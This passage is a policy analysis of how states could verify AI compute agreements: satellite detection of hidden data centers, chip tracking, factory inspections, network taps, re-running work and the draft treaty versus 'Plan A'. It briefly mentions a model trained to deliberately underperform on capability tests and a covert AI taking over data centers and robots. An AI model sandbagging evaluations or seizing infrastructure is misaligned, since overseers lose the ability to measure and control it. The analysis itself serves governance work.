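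Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- **New chips.** Every new chip must go to a monitored site. Governments would track chips from the factory to the data center and stop production at any factory where they couldn't do so.
- **Hidden capacity.** Governments must find the chips that already exist outside monitored sites. Most would come to light through declarations when states join the agreement, and detection has to find the rest.
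- **Monitored sites.** Chips at known sites must not do forbidden work. Inspectors and equipment would check what they are doing and, in the worst case, cut the power.

The analysis covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It is limited to what is technically possible, leaving out law, cost and sovereignty, and doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

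Koopmanschap and Barten then ask what happens as dangerous training runs need less compute and smaller sites start to matter. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but still works, since inspectors check each chip individually. Tracking new chips also still works, although small thefts matter more. Detection fails first, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of those to rule out. Yet two of the eight proposals contain no measure for finding hidden capacity.

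### How small a site satellites can find

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers stands out beside a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

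A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container cooled by a type of air conditioning found in 43% of US commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but those also show only the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody disguises them. The direct evidence is a test of a data center classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The paper doesn't say how many larger sites the test included. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence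 agencies may do better.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI often starts with news or existing databases, but it told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in either. It also said that many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant compute. 100 MW is ten times the power at which the classifier began to succeed. An automated search would also have to avoid flagging too many factories and hospitals, because someone must check each flagged site.

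The limit is on power and cooling, so the number of chips it allows depends on their efficiency. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A developer limited to chips half as efficient as the H100 would reach 10 MW with 5,000 H100-equivalents. Better domestic chips would let the developer hide more compute in a site of the same size.

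AI development is harder to find when developers disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the top of that range difficult to conceal. They are very uncertain about their account of active concealment.

### How the compute threshold changes the search

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the training run that governments want to catch. As before, assume that each H100-equivalent performs 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or 40% of its top 8-bit speed. A site with *N* of them then completes a run of *F* FLOP in

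days = *F* ÷ (*N* × 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400)

| H100-equivalents | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |

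Training at 16-bit precision runs at about half the speed, so all the times in the table double. A 1,000-chip site would then pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month, and a 10,000-chip site would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellites can help considerably in enforcing a 10<sup>27</sup> limit, because a developer would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents, drawing around 80 MW, to finish such a run in six months. They are of very little use for a 10<sup>24</sup> limit, which a container of 100 chips can pass in under five months. The proposal with that limit would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, but a cluster of about that size would draw only about 16 kW,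 too little for any satellite to find it.

Choosing between these limits partly means choosing which capabilities to prevent, so governments can't simply pick the limit that is easiest to enforce. The limit needed to prevent a given capability also falls over time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by 10× a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. A satellite search that is adequate now would miss most of the relevant sites by then, unless governments had also slowed research into more efficient training. Spreading one run over several sites also makes the search harder.

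### What changes when a rival state makes chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track all new chips today because so few companies make them, and they expect this concentration to last for the coming years. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

China's AI chips also come from only a few companies, but the United States could track Ascend chips from the factory only if China agreed.

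Governments that control all new chips have to find existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But if new chips keep reaching hidden sites, governments have to keep searching, even in regions they cleared the year before.

Without suppliers' records, outsiders also lose their best check on how much they have missed. Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster by subtracting the chips that analysts can trace to an owner from total chip production. They estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for. Outsiders can't use this method if they don't know how many chips a factory made.

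A large chip factory would be very difficult to build without attracting foreign attention because it needs clean rooms, heavy power supplies, specialized machines and a skilled workforce. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible at present because of the size and complexity required. Even if simpler chips became enough for a dangerous training run, a covert factory would be easier to find than the data centers using its chips.

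But a state can divert chips from a known factory instead of building a secret one. A satellite can show that SMIC has built a new plant, but not how many of its wafers become Ascend processors instead of phone chips. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents. Diverting 5% would provide 44,000 a year, enough for four sites of the size that satellites can usually find or 44 smaller sites that they probably can't.

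Suppliers outside China still provide some information. SMIC uses foreign chipmaking machines, and their makers know how many they delivered and roughly how many wafers each can process. These figures give an upper limit on SMIC's production. The supply of foreign memory also limits how many chips Huawei can finish, although smuggling makes that limit less certain. Both limits will disappear as Chinese companies replace the imports. Other governments will then lose a way to see what China is building, as well as the power to deny it supplies.

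### How well outsiders count chips today

It is much easier to learn who bought an AI chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how much of the world's AI compute the public can trace. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. Its catalog of sites covered only 15% of the total, though it was meant to include just large facilities.

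Even the ownership data contains errors that could hide a large project. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, around 5% of the world total, to the "Other" category, even though the companies involved were American and publish accounts.

For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of supply, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

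| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk has 90% confidence in the range for the total. The estimate for Chinese-made chips is less uncertain than those for smuggled and rented chips, most of which are American designs. Chinese chip companies report sales to investors, and some plan to list on a stock exchange, which requires detailed disclosure. Smugglers hide their trade, and cloud companies keep their customers confidential. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of news of one alleged smuggling scheme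 involving Supermicro employees.

Outsiders may be able to track some sales by a supplier outside the US-allied chain. However, Chinese companies publish sales figures for their own reasons, and the Chinese government could tell them to stop. It could also exempt deliveries to a secret project from reporting.

A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. He also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is evidence for the figure, but some of it may be luck because the supply-side range is wide.

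An official Chinese figure allows another rough comparison. According to a reader of the ChinaTalk article, a government speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP). If that figure refers to 16-bit precision, at which an H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's total of about 1.8 million without rented chips. If it refers to 8-bit precision, it equals only about 800,000, and the two totals don't agree.

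Comparisons between countries vary even more. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts US compute at roughly 16 times China's, while Epoch AI's figures on where chips have ended up since 2022 imply about seven times. The sources may cover different dates or count rented chips differently.

The demand method needs no suppliers' records, so in principle it could still work if China no longer depended on the global supply chain at all. But it relies on Chinese companies releasing models and attracting users whom analysts can count, and a covert project would do neither. Washington can therefore use these methods to estimate roughly how much compute China has, but not to determine whether 2% of it is missing from known sites.

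### How much a state could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes "Plan A", an agreement in which the United States and China monitor each other's AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement estimates that China could gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a covert project (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

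The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. If the agreement began then, the interval would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In the version of the scenario with a covert project, China has about 500,000.

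Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments would find the other 98.5% of chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide. The governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate therefore relies partly on customer records, which are missing for Chinese-made chips.

For now, China's low chip production limits how much compute it could hide. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so even if China hid a third of it, the hidden chips would be about 1% of the world's new AI compute. China could hide a larger share if its production grows faster than everyone else's. A covert project would also have more chips if China started diverting them earlier.

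#### Whether a hidden 1% would matter

In absolute terms, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of compute, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about 29 days on the assumptions used above. A covert project of this size would defeat an agreement meant to prevent every such run.

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would still fall behind. It expects about half of the world's compute to go to AI research, which would give the open developers a 200-fold advantage over 500,000 hidden chips. The open developers would also keep adding compute, and the agreement restricts improvements in algorithms, which a covert project could copy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage.

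The argument depends heavily on those restrictions. If the covert project could make its training *r* times more efficient each year, it would overcome a 200-fold disadvantage, and match what the open developers could do at the start, in log 200 ÷ log *r* years. This takes 2.3 years at 10× a year, 4.8 at 3×, and 13 at 1.5×. A small project would probably find improvements more slowly than the whole industry does today, because testing ideas also takes compute. But if it found them quickly, or learned them from others, ten years would be too optimistic.

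The advantage a hidden project could gain also depends on whether developers working openly keep making progress. In a discussion of Plan A, one of its authors wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under the plan, but might give a large one if the rest of the world had stopped developing AI and dismantled its chip industry. After years of secret research, the hidden project could then be close to automating AI research while nobody else was in a position to respond.

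A critic in the same discussion preferred dismantling the chip industry anyway. The critic thought espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, and that governments that had destroyed their own factories would be willing to attack it. The critic also argued that turning a secret AI into military power would take robots, drones and more chips, which would be much easier to notice in a world without an advanced computing industry. Under Plan A, the same AI might take over existing data centers and robots. The 70% figure is one person's guess, and it depends on how many people the project employs and how long it runs.

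Unclear evidence is another difficulty. The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% covers the share of world compute China could gather without giving Washington *unambiguous* proof, so Washington might well have suspicions. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique of the plan, points out that someone would have to decide whether an unexplained gap in the records was an accounting error or a covert project. As a share of world compute, the mistake Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was more than three times the top of that interval. Government inspectors would have better data than Epoch AI, but they would also face an opponent trying to make a covert project look like an accounting error.

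## Verifying an agreement between states that make their own chips

Governments can learn far more about a rival's AI development if the rival agrees to admit inspectors, who can count chips, watch factories and check what the chips compute. A 1987 arms control treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's former missile factories for 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws on that treaty for a draft AI treaty, but notes that inspectors can learn little about what a chip can do from its outside.

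*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims, and that the state does no large undeclared AI work at known or hidden data centers. Satellites and spies can help find hidden data centers, but most other verification requires the state's consent.

### What separate chip industries change

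If both states used only Nvidia chips, China would have to trust American hardware, but both sides could work from the same sales records. Once each state makes its own chips, neither can rely on monitoring functions in the other's chips. A Huawei chip could report harmless work while doing something else. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or fabrication, finds that no single technique protects well enough.

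In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya adopts the strict rule that a state should not trust any digital device it did not make, even after inspecting it. A second chip industry helps because China can build the devices that check American data centers, and the United States can build those that check Chinese ones. A country with no chip factories would have to rely on someone else's equipment.

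Losing access to chip production records is a bigger problem for verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because few companies make up that chain. Tracking Chinese-made chips this way would require China to open its factories to inspectors.

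Inspection also puts secrets at risk. AI developers want to protect their models, training methods and customers' data. Chipmakers also have secrets, such as their yields. If Washington learned SMIC's true yields, it would know which of its export controls are working.

### Declaring chips and factories

The draft treaty gives each member 120 days to submit a register of its AI chips, listing their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. Members must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

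Inspectors compare the register with sales records and with the chips they find on site. This catches a state that leaves out a data center or understates how many chips are in one. Inspectors can count chips of any make, but whether they can check sales records depends on who holds those records. Until inspectors saw Huawei's sales records, China could omit several hundred thousand H100-equivalents from its declaration and still be within ChinaTalk's estimated range for the number of Chinese-made chips.

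### Counting what the factories make

At the factory, inspectors check that the number of wafers going in, multiplied by the number of dies on each and the share that work, matches the number of processors coming out. That count should then match the number of chips that packaging plants finish and data centers install. The comparison catches diversion, and it works for any manufacturer that admits inspectors.

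The weak point is the yield, the share of dies that work, which the factory's managers know much better than the inspectors do. Suppose a production line prints 2 million processor dies a year and 45% of them work, but the managers report 42%. They could set aside 60,000 good dies, enough for 30,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies and watch them being destroyed. Similarly, the draft treaty treats broken finished chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

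Inspectors also have to tell AI chips from the phone chips that the same factory may produce. Scher and colleagues consider this easy, partly because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR may not use this memory, so inspectors need to examine the processors as well.

China would want the same access to the factories that supply the United States, and most of those are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

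### Recording network traffic

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every cable that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap copies the traffic without interrupting it, then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.

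The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the inspected state keeps the data. Inspectors can later ask for any part of the data, compute its hash and compare it with the original hash. This catches a state that edits or invents records after the fact. The taps sit on the cables, so they work with any make of chip. To guard against a compromised tap, Cankaya proposes having several devices from different supply chains hash the same traffic and comparing the results.

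Taps at the edge of a cluster miss the traffic between its chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps inside a data center would account for about 0.2% to 1.5% of its total cost. These taps would probably have to sample the traffic between chips, because there is too much to record in full.

Chips can also do hidden work that produces little traffic. Inspectors could look for it by comparing the chip-hours that the declared work needs with the chip use estimated from power meters and other sensors. How much work a cheater could hide depends on the margin of error. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days and the declared work accounts for 98% of their time, 144,000 chip-hours remain. On the assumptions used earlier, that is enough for about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A cheater who used the whole gap every month could pass 10<sup>24</sup>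 FLOP in under three months, but would need about 200 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>.

### Re-running a sample of the work

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record, but not that the declared program produced it. To check that, inspectors choose some records at random, rerun the declared program on the recorded inputs, and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. This catches a state that declares it is answering users' questions while it trains a new model.

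Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. If they re-run a share *f* of the records and the cheating involves *n* of them, the chance that they miss it is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If inspectors re-run one record in a thousand, a violation that involves 5,000 records has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, and one that involves 100 records has a 90% chance. Sampling is therefore likely to catch long training runs but miss brief misuse. Cankaya argues that this may be enough, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement has to keep inspectors from catching even one violation.

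The re-runs need a data center that the inspecting state trusts to give correct results and the inspected state trusts not to leak models or user data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". In Cankaya's design, the checking computers have no outside connection and release only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the outputs match. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a basic version, which combines monitoring devices that inspectors can add to existing data centers with a checking cluster that can send out very little data.

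Re-running a computation depends more on the make of chip than any other step does. Chips round numbers and order their calculations differently, so an American chip may not exactly reproduce a Huawei chip's output. Inspectors could use Huawei chips for the re-runs, but then the United States would have to guard against hidden functions in them. Inspectors could instead accept small differences in output, but a cheater could then hide some information in those differences.

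### Inspecting suspect sites

Under the draft treaty, the governing council can order a challenge inspection if records are inconsistent or a whistleblower identifies a building. The state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order. While waiting to enter, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Because inspectors check the building itself, they can find a hidden cluster regardless of who made its chips.

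The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires the council to approve each one by consensus. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but someone would still have to act on the violation.

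A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a software error or a cosmic ray that changes a stored value. The agreement won't last if inspectors treat every fault as cheating, but if they excuse faults too readily, cheaters will pass off their violations as faults. Cankaya recommends testing the equipment to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing in advance on how much more a state must disclose after each unexplained result.

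### Checks inside the chip and checks around it

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would put much of this monitoring into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. The second processor could certify, for example, that a model took less than a stated amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the keys used to sign such statements.

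To win both sides' trust, Petrie and colleagues would publish the design and let every party monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors. But publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design as an unsolved problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are ready now, but counting operations on the chip and proving how a developer trained a model need more research. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can make it impossible.

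The table compares the main methods, drawing on estimates from Ansari, Cankaya and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What both sides must trust | Readiness | Cost | Works on any make of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring built into chips | The design, the factory and the seal | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Under 1% of chip area in one design, plus the cost of replacing old chips | Only if every chipmaker adopts it |
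| Taps and re-running | The guards, the wiring and the checking cluster | Parts exist, but the full system needs development | 0.2% to 1.5% of data center cost for internal taps, plus the cluster | Taps do, but re-running is harder |
| Power and other sensors | The sensors and the estimates of normal use | Coarse checks are ready, precise accounting is not | No firm estimate | Yes, after calibration |
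| Inspectors on site | The inspectors and their access | Ready now | Staff at every site | Yes |

If work on built-in monitoring began at the end of 2026, the monitoring would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may need fewer foreign chipmaking machines, and the monitoring would cover its chips only if China chose to install it. Off-chip verification suits two separate chip industries better, because inspectors can add it to existing chips without any chipmaker's help.

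Another off-chip method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Running a model for users requires little communication between groups, but training across many groups requires a lot. Suppose inspectors limit each group to 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text. Sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. The low-communication training methods described earlier could cut that time to minutes.

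Such limits also don't restrict training within a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. If these were H100s, they could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 16 weeks under the earlier assumptions. A Huawei CloudMatrix 384 system could do it in about seven weeks, so a rule written for Nvidia's smaller groups of chips could be too loose for Huawei's.

### What tests have shown so far

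The results available in 2026 come from tests of separate parts of a verification system. One part is wiping a rack's memory and reloading only approved models, so that a hidden training run can't accumulate progress. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, this took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping long-term storage outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

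Repeating a computation exactly looks more practical. DeepSeek has reported that software that makes results repeatable reduces speed only minimally, and the US developer Thinking Machines has reported a 5% loss. Making a whole data center repeatable is harder, because one unpredictable component can keep the results from matching, and any software update can introduce one.

As a fallback for re-running computations, Cankaya proposes the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a computation was correct without revealing the data. In one test on small models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. At that rate, a data center that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one in every billion results. That may be enough to catch large violations, but proofs for models that read long texts could take much longer.

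### A treaty to stop large training runs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can recall open-weight models that have already been released.

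Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared, monitored site. They chose this threshold because 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. If inspectors can't confirm what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off.

The draft's plan to track new chips assumes that chip production is concentrated. Scher and colleagues call the supply chain narrow, easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, although they acknowledge China's emerging chip industry. If China joined, inspectors would have twice as much work, but the plan would still work. The draft requires any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips.

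The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state could use the machines to build up its factories and then leave the treaty. Under these restrictions, China's chipmakers might never catch up with TSMC. In return, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so China would gain access to better chips by giving up much of its effort to make its own.

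States that stay out of the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent monitored computing in member states, though members could cut off that access too. If one of these states pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its facilities.

Refusing to sell chips to outsiders works well if both chipmaking powers have joined the agreement, because outsiders then have nowhere else to buy them. It works badly against an outsider with its own factories, especially if that outsider is China.

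A member that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, but it might not comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon despite the consequences. A country that makes its own chips would have even less reason to hand over its equipment, since it could keep making them after other countries stopped selling to it.

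### The US-China deal in Plan A

Plan A lets AI development continue under joint supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would order chipmakers to supply only licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories. All chips would go to licensed data centers called "whitesites". Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause with models about as capable as the most capable humans, and use those models to work on safety.

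| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades | Slow progress, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Main limit | Size of training runs | Capabilities of models |
| Existing chips | Monitor all groups above 16 H100-equivalents | Move nearly all chips to licensed sites |
| New chips | Production continues where inspectors can track it | Production continues for licensed customers |
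| Other countries | Lose access to chips if they stay out | Follow the rules in return for data centers, AI access and a share of the wealth |

The plan already allows for two supply chains. Astral Codex Ten names Huawei and SMIC alongside Nvidia and TSMC, and calls control of the chip supply easy because so few companies are involved. This assumes that each chain remains concentrated in a few companies and that those companies obey one of the two governments. Auditors could watch a handful of SMIC plants, but they would have more trouble if many Chinese companies could make useful AI chips with domestic machines, or if a third country built its own chip industry.

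Plan A's limit is harder to verify than the draft treaty's, because inspectors must measure what a model can do as well as how much compute its developer used. A developer could train a model to deliberately do badly in tests. Petrie and colleagues consider it a very difficult open problem to test models reliably despite this kind of cheating.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for making decisions, so it's unclear what would happen if American experts thought the limit could safely rise and Chinese experts disagreed. But under the draft treaty, a proposed change fails unless both governments agree. That rule could also stop them from tightening a limit that had become too loose.

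### Sovereignty, spying and preparation time

Many states would object to letting foreigners monitor or control their computers. They would object most to remote off-switches, because whoever controlled the switches could shut down another country's AI industry. An agreement could require several governments to approve any shutdown, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail. A simpler option is to leave out the switches and rely on taps and meters, which can reveal a violation without giving anyone the power to stop a chip.

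Domestic law could also hinder an agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president couldn't simply reorganize private data centers, because Congress controls the money and courts protect property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over chips for public use and compensate the owners. They also note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

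The fear of spying is well founded, but limits on outgoing data protect models much better than ideas. If a sealed checking cluster leaked 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method could leak out in 80 seconds. At chip factories, inspectors would see valuable information simply by doing their job.

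Military work is even more sensitive. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The draft treaty would let sensitive data centers allow less foreign access and rely more on automated checks. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but those data centers would be an obvious place for a cheating state to hide work.

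Estimates of preparation time vary with the method. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using existing parts. Scher and Thiergart think most methods need years of research, but that greater physical access can often replace missing technology. States in a hurry could therefore start with more inspectors and more chips switched off, and reduce both as the equipment improved. Developing the equipment early would make the political choice easier, since an agreement would be less burdensome by the time governments considered one.

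### Verifying limits on research

Algorithmic progress would weaken the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, just as it weakens compute thresholds. If training became 3× more efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to give the same protection. At 10× a year, it would have to fall to one chip in about 15 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and into training spread across unmonitored sites.

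Verifying an agreement between states that make their own chips depends more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Tracking those people seems feasible, but about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

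Computer records can help inspectors detect forbidden research. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors compare the program with the list before the run begins. A new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The check works on any make of chip, but it misses smaller experiments. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed, especially if they were working on an entirely different kind of AI.

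Debate in 2026 over Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, also raised the question of whether AI research should be open or secret. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress but makes research ideas public. One critic wanted to restrict publication and place American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method and could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

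Openness makes it easier for each side to see whether the other has made a breakthrough, but it also gives new methods to countries outside the agreement. A participant in the same discussion preferred to restrict compute heavily, which would slow algorithmic progress, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. That approach depends on controlling chip production everywhere. If a country outside the agreement has its own chip factories, it can use the published methods on as many chips as it can make.

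## Reaching developers through their own governments, markets and suppliers

A developer that doesn't need American chips is still subject to some state's law. Its own government can license it, inspect it, fine it or shut it down. Other governments have weaker tools. They can set conditions for selling in their markets, or reach an understanding with the state that supplies the developer's chips.

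### What China requires of its developers

China's first AI rules dealt mainly with what people see online. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies the most concrete as the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on synthetic media, and the then-draft rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Under the generative AI rules, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep illegal content out of the chatbot's answers and use lawfully obtained training data. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

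Under a 2024 technical standard, a company preparing for the assessment writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

These duties begin when a service opens to the public in China. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model for its own research, or for a government client, without going through the assessment.

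Newer rules cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

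### What China enforces, and for which risks

In 2026 the CAC penalized two ByteDance apps, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng, for breaking rules on labeling AI-made content, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A regulator can spot a missing label by using the app, but finding dangerous capabilities takes expert testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical center, said in an interview that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

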